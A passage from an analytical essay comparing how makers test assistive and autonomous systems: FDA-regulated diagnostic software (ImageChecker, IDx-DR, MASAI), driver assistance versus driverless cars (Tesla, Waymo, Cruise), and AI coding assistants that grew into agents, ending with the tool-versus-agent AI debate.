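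MYCIN did much the same job in the 1970s, and its developers had outside specialists judge its advice blind. The maker of a similar program could now sell it without showing the FDA any test results, though probably not if the program were for meningitis. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The concession can cover software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from ordinary records, but not software that predicts one in the next 24 hours. The 2022 guidance also treated urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion, but the agency now considers it only under the fourth, alongside automation bias.

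In its guidance, the FDA defines automation bias much as human factors researchers do and notes that urgency makes it worse. In response, it mostly recommends giving users information. Makers should describe the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind the algorithm and the results of any validation studies, and should tell the user when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. In some cases they "may need to perform usability testing", but the guidance does not call for testing doctors with planted errors.

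This kind of guidance is not binding. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the agency also withdrew a separate 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

### A second look at mammograms

Computer-aided detection in mammography is the longest test of an advisory product that the FDA did regulate. The agency approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker on 26 June 1998, according to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. The product went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. The FDA said radiologists were to read the mammogram in the usual way, then switch on the software and look again at the areas it marked. That order is a form of the answer-first design that later experiments found to reduce over-reliance.

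The case for a second look at mammograms was strong. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers radiologists found in routine screening, they missed about 20, and that in half of those they had overlooked cancerous features. The manufacturer submitted clinical studies covering more than 40,000 mammograms. An FDA medical officer told the agency's advisory panel that the software could mark 31 to 44 per cent more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were then identifying, and the panel endorsed it unanimously, as The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported.

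Much of the early evidence for this kind of software showed only that it could mark cancers on selected mammograms. At the 1996 workshop, for instance, Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago reported that his group's program had marked 86 per cent of the cancers found by screening among its first 1,149 patients, and about half of the lesions that radiologists had missed. Such results did not establish whether patients benefited, because a mark helps only if a radiologist acts on it, and these programs also put one or two false marks on each image.

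Experiments with radiologists were flawed in a different way, because their test cases included far too many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that earlier readers had passed as normal. With the software, they identified on average 42.1 per cent of the cancers, up from 32.2 per cent, but they also recalled 23.9 per cent of the healthy women, up from 16.9 per cent. In this set of cases, that is roughly two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, which many women would accept.

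In ordinary screening, only about five women in 1,000 have cancer. If the percentages from the test held there, doctors using the tool would find one extra cancer and raise about 140 extra false alarms for every 2,000 women screened. The true ratio would differ because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to detect, but a tool that makes doctors more suspicious will always look better on a test set in which a quarter of the women have cancer than it would in ordinary screening.

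Payment did more than evidence to spread computer-aided detection software. By 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5 per cent of US screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74 per cent of Medicare patients' mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and puts the cost at more than $400 million a year.

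Lehman and colleagues then studied what benefit the spending had brought. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women, between 2003 and 2009. The mammograms were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and the study used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| | With software | Without software |
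|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers caught, by the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software, when they might still have been learning to use it, made no difference. The last row is the most worrying because it compares the same doctors with themselves. Lehman and colleagues mention earlier research that likely explains it, in which radiologists were more apt to dismiss a visible lesion if the software had left it unmarked. They warned that the last row's result came from a subgroup. The women were also not randomly assigned, so the 107 radiologists may have seen different kinds of patients with the software than without it. The study is much stronger evidence that the software brought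 no benefit than that it did harm.

It also agreed with a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, which had found that the software raised recalls without significantly raising the number of cancers found. By 2015 the product had been on sale for 17 years. The FDA had approved a plan for a post-approval study in February 1999, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*, but no finding led to a withdrawal. In a commentary excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), the physician Joshua Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software. The FDA has since moved this type of software from its highest risk class to the middle one.

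### IDx-DR and its 900 patients

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph each eye twice, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease, or that the images are too poor to judge. No clinician interprets the images. The FDA reviewed the product through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

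The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a trial that tested the software with inexperienced camera operators. The operators had to attest that they had never photographed an eye before, and they received only four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer who did not know the software's result took more detailed images with a different camera. Three experienced readers at an independent centre graded these images, also without seeing the software's output, and their majority verdict was treated as the correct grade.

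The company had set its pass marks in advance at 85 per cent for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detects) and 82.5 per cent for specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears). The software detected 173 of 198 people with the disease, or 87.4 per cent, and cleared 556 of 621 without it, or 89.5 per cent. It detected everyone with a more advanced grade of retinopathy.

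Sensitivity passed only narrowly, and its confidence interval ran from 81.9 to 92.9 per cent, so the true figure could be below the pass mark. The main analysis also left out people without a usable result, 35 of whom lacked a completed reference grading. If all 35 had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent. The company had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, so disease was fairly common in the trial and 73 per cent of positive results were correct. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, slightly less than half of the software's positive results would be correct. The FDA accepted the false positives partly because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. It accepted some missed cases because the disease advances slowly and repeat tests give further chances to catch it.

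The trial tested the product with its intended users, in the intended setting, and against a standard that the company had fixed before seeing the results. It did not compare the software with a doctor, or follow patients to see whether they went to the specialist or kept their sight.

### Who should pay for a wrong diagnosis

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and two co-authors argued in 2020 that the maker of an autonomous diagnostic system should be liable for harm from its output when clinics use it properly and for its approved purpose. With an assistive system, the clinician makes the diagnosis and would remain liable. The American Medical Association had adopted a similar position on autonomous systems in 2019, asking their developers to accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance.

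The reasoning is that responsibility should go to whoever can control the result. A family doctor who buys IDx-DR cannot read a retinal photograph well enough to check the software's diagnosis, so blaming the doctor for a missed case would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A radiologist using ImageChecker can see the whole mammogram and reach a different answer. The proposal also benefits those who made it. A company that accepts liability can sell more easily to nervous clinics, and the association represents doctors, who would avoid that liability.

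The proposal would affect testing by changing s, the share of the damage that a maker expects to bear. It would push s towards 1 for autonomous products and leave it low for assistive ones, so makers of autonomous products would gain much more from an expensive trial. A maker could also reduce its liability by adding an approval button to an autonomous product. A better rule would make the clinician liable only where the maker had shown that clinicians can catch the software's mistakes, so that the "assistive" category would not protect makers who had done little testing.

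Liability depends on more than autonomy. At the 1996 workshop, a representative of device manufacturers asked whether FDA approval could serve as a defence in court. The US Supreme Court largely said yes in 2008, when its ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocked most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval. ImageChecker had that protection as well as a radiologist to take the blame. The published proposal can't explain IDx-DR's trial, because the trial came first, although the company may have expected to carry the liability from the start.

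### Whether autonomy brought the stricter test

The evidence on IDx-DR, which is autonomous, was more directly relevant than the evidence on ImageChecker, which assists a doctor. But the comparison only weakly supports the idea that makers test harder when no doctor reviews the machine's output. The products are 20 years apart, and only ImageChecker went through premarket approval, the stricter legal route.

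The two makers also faced tests of very different difficulty. IDx needed to know how often its software was right, and fewer than 200 people with the disease gave a tolerable answer. R2 needed to know how much its software improved radiologists who already caught most cancers. For a trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of women in each group is about:

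7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates without and with the software. Detecting a rise from 4.1 to 4.9 cancers per 1,000 women would require about 110,000 women in each group. Assistive products have weaker evidence, perhaps partly because helping an expert has a small effect, and small effects require large trials to detect.

Products closer in date to IDx-DR make a fairer comparison. In May 2018, a month after IDx-DR, the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, which marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays for a clinician to consider. In April 2021 it authorised GI Genius, a detection program for colonoscopies. The FDA reviewed both through the De Novo route and put them in the same middle risk class as IDx-DR.

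| Product | Who decides | Main evidence before authorisation | People tested with and without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (2018) | Software | Prospective trial with 900 patients and preset pass marks | No, but novices operated it |
| OsteoDetect (2018) | Clinician | Retrospective studies of 1,000 X-rays and of 24 clinicians reading 200 cases | Yes |
| GI Genius (2021) | Clinician | Randomised trial in Italy | Yes |

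OsteoDetect's maker used old X-rays instead of recruiting patients, which fits the view that assistive products get easier tests. GI Genius does not fit that view, because its trial was a randomised comparison of doctors at work, which is stronger evidence than a study of accuracy alone. In the FDA's main analysis of the trial, doctors found a confirmed adenoma or cancer in 55.1 per cent of patients with the software and 42.0 per cent without it. The trial could not, however, reveal the possible loss of skill that the Polish centres later reported.

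Autonomous devices have also reached the market on thin evidence. A defibrillator for public places analyses the heart's rhythm and decides whether to allow a shock, and an untrained bystander can't check that decision. For decades makers could sell these devices by showing that a new model was substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA did not require premarket approval until 2015, after about 72,000 reports of failures in under ten years and 111 recalls. Many of those failures came from faulty parts and manufacturing rather than bad decisions by the software. Even so, the devices' autonomy and the obvious danger to life had not led the FDA to require the stricter review earlier.

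When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it set special controls for every later device of the same type. These include clinical trials under realistic conditions, a training programme, tests of whether the training works, and a plan for deciding which software changes need a new review. A competitor that runs a careful trial today may therefore only be complying with these controls. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* argues that regulators could demand more evidence on how doctors and nurses react to a program's output, which would matter most for the assistive products.

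### The MASAI trial

The strongest trial of an AI system in breast screening comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial program that scores each mammogram for risk. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read mammograms with low or medium scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists also saw the program's marks on the riskier mammograms.

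With the program, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. They recalled 2.1 per cent of women, compared with 1.9 per cent without it. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and which better screening should prevent.

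In the latest results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, the rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore showed that the new arrangement was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance, but not whether it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with the program and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

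MASAI shows that an assistive tool need not fail as the older software did. It is weaker evidence that makers of assistive products test them well, because academic researchers led the trial, the program was already on sale in Europe, and the FDA did not require the trial. The program was also not purely assistive. A radiologist read every mammogram, but the software decided whether a second radiologist would read it too. Removing a reader was the change that most obviously needed a safety trial, and in that respect MASAI tested automation.

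### The clearance files that would decide it

Three modern products and a few older ones are too small a sample to separate the effect of autonomy from that of other factors. Researchers could build a much better sample from the FDA's files. They could match each autonomous diagnostic product authorised since 2018 with an assistive one authorised within a year or two of it, in the same risk class and for a disease in which a missed case does similar harm. They would record whether each maker recruited patients prospectively, set its pass marks beforehand, tested the product with its intended operators and counted unusable results as failures. For assistive products, they would also record whether the maker compared clinicians with and without the software. They would give makers no credit for anything that special controls already required.

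If hazard explains the difference in testing, matching products by hazard should remove most of it, but if autonomy itself leads to stricter testing, the autonomous products should still be tested more strictly after matching.

Those files would not include the advisory programs that escape regulation, which worry the sceptics most. One way to study these programs is to compare how companies tested them before and after the FDA's January 2026 guidance. Under the 2022 guidance, makers of software that gives a single recommendation had reason to prepare evidence for the FDA, but many no longer do. Hospitals could require these companies to share test records from both periods before buying their software. A company that kept running trials with doctors after the FDA stopped expecting them would have a safety practice that did not depend on the regulator.

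## Driver assistance and driverless cars

Cars allow a closer comparison than medical software because one company can sell similar software both as an aid to drivers and as a replacement for them. Tesla sells car owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. It also runs robotaxis, which it intends to operate without anyone supervising from the driver's seat. The law treats the two very differently, based on an engineering classification.

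### The line between Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that most regulators use, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. It distinguishes controlling steering and speed from noticing and responding to what is on the road. The levels also depend on who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
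|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when alerted | Within limits |
| 4 | System | System | System | Within limits |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road and correct the software the whole time. At Level 4 the software does all the driving within set limits, such as one part of a city, and anyone in the driver's seat counts as a passenger.

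Although Level 2 is called driver assistance, the software turns and changes lanes without the driver approving each move. The driver has to notice a mistake in time to correct it, and Bainbridge thought people do this kind of monitoring badly.

The levels depend partly on what the maker expects of the person, not just on what the system can do, and they don't measure safety. Automatic emergency braking acts on its own but counts as Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, classes a prototype as an automated driving system if its maker intends it to drive itself when finished, even with a safety operator on board. Two people could therefore be watching software drive similar cars, one as a customer using a Level 2 system and the other as an employee testing a Level 4 prototype.

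### Permits and crash reports

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads, but not a Level 2 car. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter rules for permit holders on 28 April. A company has to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one.

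The company also has to submit a safety case. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains that the case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance. NHTSA only invites companies to assess their own safety, and they have tended to send it high-level descriptions of their products.

The safety case matters more than the number of miles driven. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, according to the benchmark that the robotaxi company Waymo uses for its cities. At that rate, an average driver has about a 69 per cent chance of covering 100,000 miles without an injury crash (e^−0.377), so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of safety.

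For years California also made companies report disengagements, which are instances when the software gave up control or the test driver took it back. These counts were hard to interpret because a cautious test driver has more disengagements than an inattentive one. Under the new rules, companies mainly report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area or speed, or revoke the company's permit.

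NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires crash reports at both levels. A system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a maker isn't exempt from reporting if the software handed over control just before impact.

| Duty | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| California permit and safety case | No | Yes |
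| Federal report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | The same, and also any crash after which a vehicle is towed |
| Federal monthly report | No | Less serious crashes, generally with property damage above $1,000 |
| Federal report of miles driven | No | No |

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* attributes the stricter criteria to the higher level of automation. It also warns that makers of Level 2 cars may never hear about some crashes, because many privately owned cars send little data back. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential. Kidd (2024), in *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, wrote that more than 80 per cent of the descriptions involving partial automation were redacted as confidential.

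The order runs until April 2028, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* describes a plan to make it permanent. The main federal initiatives of 2026 concern driverless cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how these cars behave on the road. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that, a week earlier, the head of NHTSA had told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles.

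This supports the sceptics' claim that assistive products face lighter scrutiny. The lighter rules make sense if drivers supervise Level 2 systems, but neither California nor NHTSA requires a company to prove that drivers do so before it sells the car.

### What Tesla told California and its customers

Tesla told California's DMV that its software was assistive. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) describes two letters to the agency. In November 2020 Tesla wrote that its test version could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and several other hazards. In December it wrote that the feature for city streets would remain at Level 2 even after full release. The Deep Dive quotes Tesla's explanation that it expected no changes that "would shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system".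 DDT is the dynamic driving task, meaning all the moment-to-moment work of driving.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was more optimistic in public. On 9 March 2021 DMV officials held a call with Tesla staff, including Autopilot engineer CJ Moore. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," the DMV wrote in a memo that Insurance Journal (2021) quotes. Tesla explained that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement when he spoke of Level 5. Emails released by the California DMV (2021) show that it followed up with a letter to Tesla on 21 April. In the letter, the DMV encouraged the company to communicate clearly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

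Classifying its software as Level 2 let Tesla test it unfinished on public roads, with customers at the wheel, without the permit that a company developing a Level 4 car needed even to test with its own employees. The letters don't prove that Tesla chose Level 2 to avoid the permit rules, since software that cannot respond to an ambulance needs a driver.

In May 2021 Tesla's website began to advertise "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and Tesla later renamed the second "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both terms misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing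 and sales licences for 30 days each.

The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before facing a sales suspension. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using the term in its Californian marketing, so the DMV did not suspend its sales.

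Tesla had described its system as assistive to the regulator but as something more ambitious to buyers. The marketing probably made the description given to the regulator less true, because drivers who believe the car drives itself have less reason to watch the road. Kidd mentions a 2019 survey that linked names such as "Autopilot" to exaggerated ideas of what a system can do. The DMV's remedy corrected the names but did not require Tesla to measure whether drivers now supervise any better.

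### How well cars keep drivers watching

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tests whether Level 2 cars help drivers do their part of the driving. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covered 14 systems from nine carmakers and luxury brands and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

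Engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, looked down at their laps, and held a foam block the size of a phone in both hands. A good system would give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver looking away. Within 20 seconds it would add a third kind or start slowing the car, and it would always start slowing within 35. None of the 14 systems met every requirement for monitoring the driver. The best, Lexus Teammate, began its warnings after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of warning within 15 seconds.

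Tesla's FSD did acceptably on reminders and emergency procedures but poorly in the other five areas. It would change lanes without driver input, and it switched off lane centering when the driver steered by hand, which discourages people from staying involved. IIHS tested a version from before a December 2023 recall, so these results may not describe the current software. IIHS expected rapid improvement across the industry, but its ratings table still listed only the same 14 systems in January 2026, and its list of announcements from May to October includes no newer safeguard ratings.

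These are bad results for a tradition that claims to design around the person. The failures were not technically difficult to fix. At least one system performed well in each category, and IIHS thought a simple software update could correct some of the others.

Studies of real crashes have found little sign that partial automation prevents them. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examined police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 49 per cent less often than Rogues without them, and Rogues with Nissan's partial automation did so 62 per cent less often. Something else about those cars or their owners probably explained the further reduction, because it was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely use partial automation. IIHS (2024) suggests better headlights,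 because the gap was widest in the dark. Among BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to how often cars drifted out of their lane.

Cicchino knew which cars had the systems but not whether drivers had switched them on. All the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. Still, emergency braking, which takes control from the driver for a second or two, has a clear record of preventing crashes that systems sharing the driving for hours lack.

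### Waymo's crash record

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
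| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It bases the figures for human drivers on police records and estimates of miles driven, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because people do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

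The last row of the table depends on about three Waymo crashes against an expected 58. That gap is too big to be luck, but deaths alone are still too rare to compare with any confidence. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers as well as old cars, so Waymo has not shown that it is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and its current cities get little snow. The comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without touching anyone, because police records leave out such crashes for human drivers too. A taxi that blocks a fire engine may not appear in crash figures either.

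IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside check, found a smaller but still large reduction in crashes. The researchers went through crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

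IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The findings therefore concern one careful developer, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to publish. The findings also can't be compared directly with the Level 2 studies, because partial automation is mainly for freeways and Waymo's comparison excludes them.

Waymo's release procedure is more relevant to safety practice than its crash rate. Waymo says it uses approval guidelines and a safety case to decide whether software is ready, then checks those decisions against crash data. Outsiders can partly verify this repeated procedure, which comes from a company that aims to remove the driver.

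### Tesla's two services

Tesla has been more cautious with its robotaxis than with its customers' cars. When it opened its Austin service in June 2025, it used a small fleet in a limited area, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area that summer, it kept a driver at the wheel because it had no California permit to carry passengers without one. Owners supervise FSD themselves, without a test driver's training or pay, wherever they choose to use it.

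On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the car, because American carmakers certify for themselves that new vehicles meet federal safety standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how much Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply. In October NHTSA began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The petition, summarised in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), cites three videos.

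*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings on Tesla's supervised systems. The two counts should not be compared, because a robotaxi crash can enter the federal data for a damaged bumper, while a crash in a customer's car usually enters only if somebody is hurt or an air bag goes off. Neither count comes with the miles driven, and a report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

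Tesla's different procedures fit the view that hazard and liability shape safety practice. A Cybercab has no driver for Tesla to blame after a crash. The lack of a driver also makes a software failure more dangerous, so even an engineer who never thought about lawsuits would have started with a few cars and a human monitor. Research tradition explains very little here, since one company wrote the software for both its driver-assistance system and its driverless cars. The public record contains little about the tests Tesla's software must pass before each kind of release, where a real difference in practice would be easiest to see.

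### Uber, Cruise and Avride

Companies that set out to replace the driver have not always been careful either. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without a permit. Although Uber was trying to automate driving, it avoided this safety rule by describing the cars as assistive, arguing that they were not legally autonomous because a person had to monitor them. California revoked the cars' registrations within days, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

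The fatal crash in Tempe that Elish discussed happened in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The board mainly blamed the safety driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its operators. Prosecutors charged only the driver.

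On 2 October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to Kidd, six US senators were concerned that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging from NHTSA and California officials. They also cited a press investigation which found that the company knew its cars often failed to detect children.

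A safety case or crash report is of little use if the company leaves out the worst part. But California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The DMV had no comparable permit to suspend over Tesla's supervised software, and its case over Tesla's marketing took more than two years from accusation to outcome. NHTSA can order or negotiate recalls at every level of automation, including Level 2, but the permit gave California a much faster way to take cars off the road.

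Having a trained person in the driver's seat does not guarantee safe testing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars that used software from Avride, another developer. All 16 cars had a safety monitor at the wheel. In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because the software could change lanes without yielding. The monitors may have prevented many other crashes, but crash reports do not include those.

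### Measuring what the supervising driver adds

Tesla could test whether supervised driving makes its customers safer by giving a random group of owners free use of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. It could then compare all their crashes, on any road, with those of similar owners who did not get it. Comparing crashes per mile with the system on and off is misleading, because owners choose when to use it and probably prefer easy roads.

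For crash rates r₁ and r₂, the earlier formula for the size of a mammography trial becomes, in miles for each group, roughly:

7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Suppose owners normally have 1.61 air-bag crashes per million miles, the rate in Waymo's benchmark. If they used FSD for 30 per cent of their miles and crashed half as often per mile while it was on, their overall crash rate would fall by 15 per cent. Tesla would need about 400 million miles in each group to detect that difference. With 100,000 owners in each group driving 1,000 miles a month, that would take four months.

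A separate comparison could isolate the supervising driver's contribution. It would use one car model with one version of the software, on the same streets at the same hours, with customers supervising some of the cars and nobody supervising the rest. Researchers would count crashes of the same severity in both groups. If one group had half as many air-bag crashes as the other, about 29 million miles per group, roughly what Waymo has driven in Austin and Atlanta combined, would be enough to detect the difference. The unsupervised cars would first need to pass the ordinary stages of driverless testing, because completing an experiment isn't a good enough reason to remove a driver.

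If the supervised cars crashed less, drivers would be catching mistakes, and regulators would have a reason to ask less of Level 2 makers. NHTSA could allow a rougher version of this comparison now by requiring every company to report its crashes along with its miles by road type and level of automation.

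## Whether AI assistants stayed assistive after release

In California, a company needs a new permit to move from driver assistance to driverless cars, but AI coding assistants made a similar move through ordinary software updates. A programmer who used GitHub Copilot in 2021 accepted or rejected each piece of code it suggested. By 2026 the same programmer could describe a task, leave, and come back to a finished change. The users and their purpose stayed much the same, so these products are a good test of whether makers kept the controls that had made the first version assistive.

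### From suggested lines to finished changes

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, launched Copilot in June 2021 as a "pair programmer", a term for one of two people writing code together at one screen. VentureBeat's *GitHub launches Copilot to power pair programming with AI* describes how the tool suggested lines or whole functions as users typed and let them look through alternatives or edit the code by hand. The suggested code ran only when the user ran it. Later versions relied less on users approving code line by line.

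| Version | What the user approves | What the user can undo or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot (2021) | Each suggestion | The editor's undo command removes a suggestion |
| Agent mode (2025) | Terminal commands, by default; file edits after the agent has made them | Edits are easy to reverse, but the effects of a command may not be |
| Coding agent (2025) | The finished change, before it joins the main code | The agent works on a separate copy and keeps a log |

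The coding agent ran in an isolated environment with restricted internet access, and the person who gave it a task could not give the required approval of the result. These controls came mostly from the way software teams already reviewed one another's work.

GitHub's early testing concentrated on the model. Before the 2021 launch, the company removed the bodies of Python functions from existing projects and had Copilot fill them in. As with MYCIN, no users took part. Copilot succeeded 43 per cent of the time on its first try and 57 per cent within ten tries. A later GitHub experiment included people but measured their speed. In it, 95 programmers wrote a small web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8 per cent less time.

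Outside researchers did more to find out whether Copilot could cause harm. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues had Copilot write 1,689 programs in situations where security mistakes are common, and about 40 per cent were vulnerable. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), by Neil Perry and colleagues, compared 47 people with and without an assistant based on a similar model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Both studies appeared after programmers had begun using Copilot, and by the time the agents arrived, the usual public evidence was again a benchmark score.

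### Why tools tend to become agents

People had argued about this change long before Copilot. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worried about superintelligent machines. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the traveller to follow or ignore. An agent would work out the same route and then drive it. He thought even an extremely capable system could work like Google Maps, by reporting which action would best achieve a goal, its other likely effects, and the alternatives. A person could then reject a terrible plan before anyone carried it out.

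The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement would not last. Part of his argument is that a person who approves every step is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't, most obviously in areas like high-speed trading.

His other, less familiar reason is that agency makes a system better at thinking, because thinking involves choosing which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which program to run. The methods that train a system to act well in the world can also train it to make these choices well. A developer who forbids all action therefore gives up some of the intelligence that made the tool attractive.

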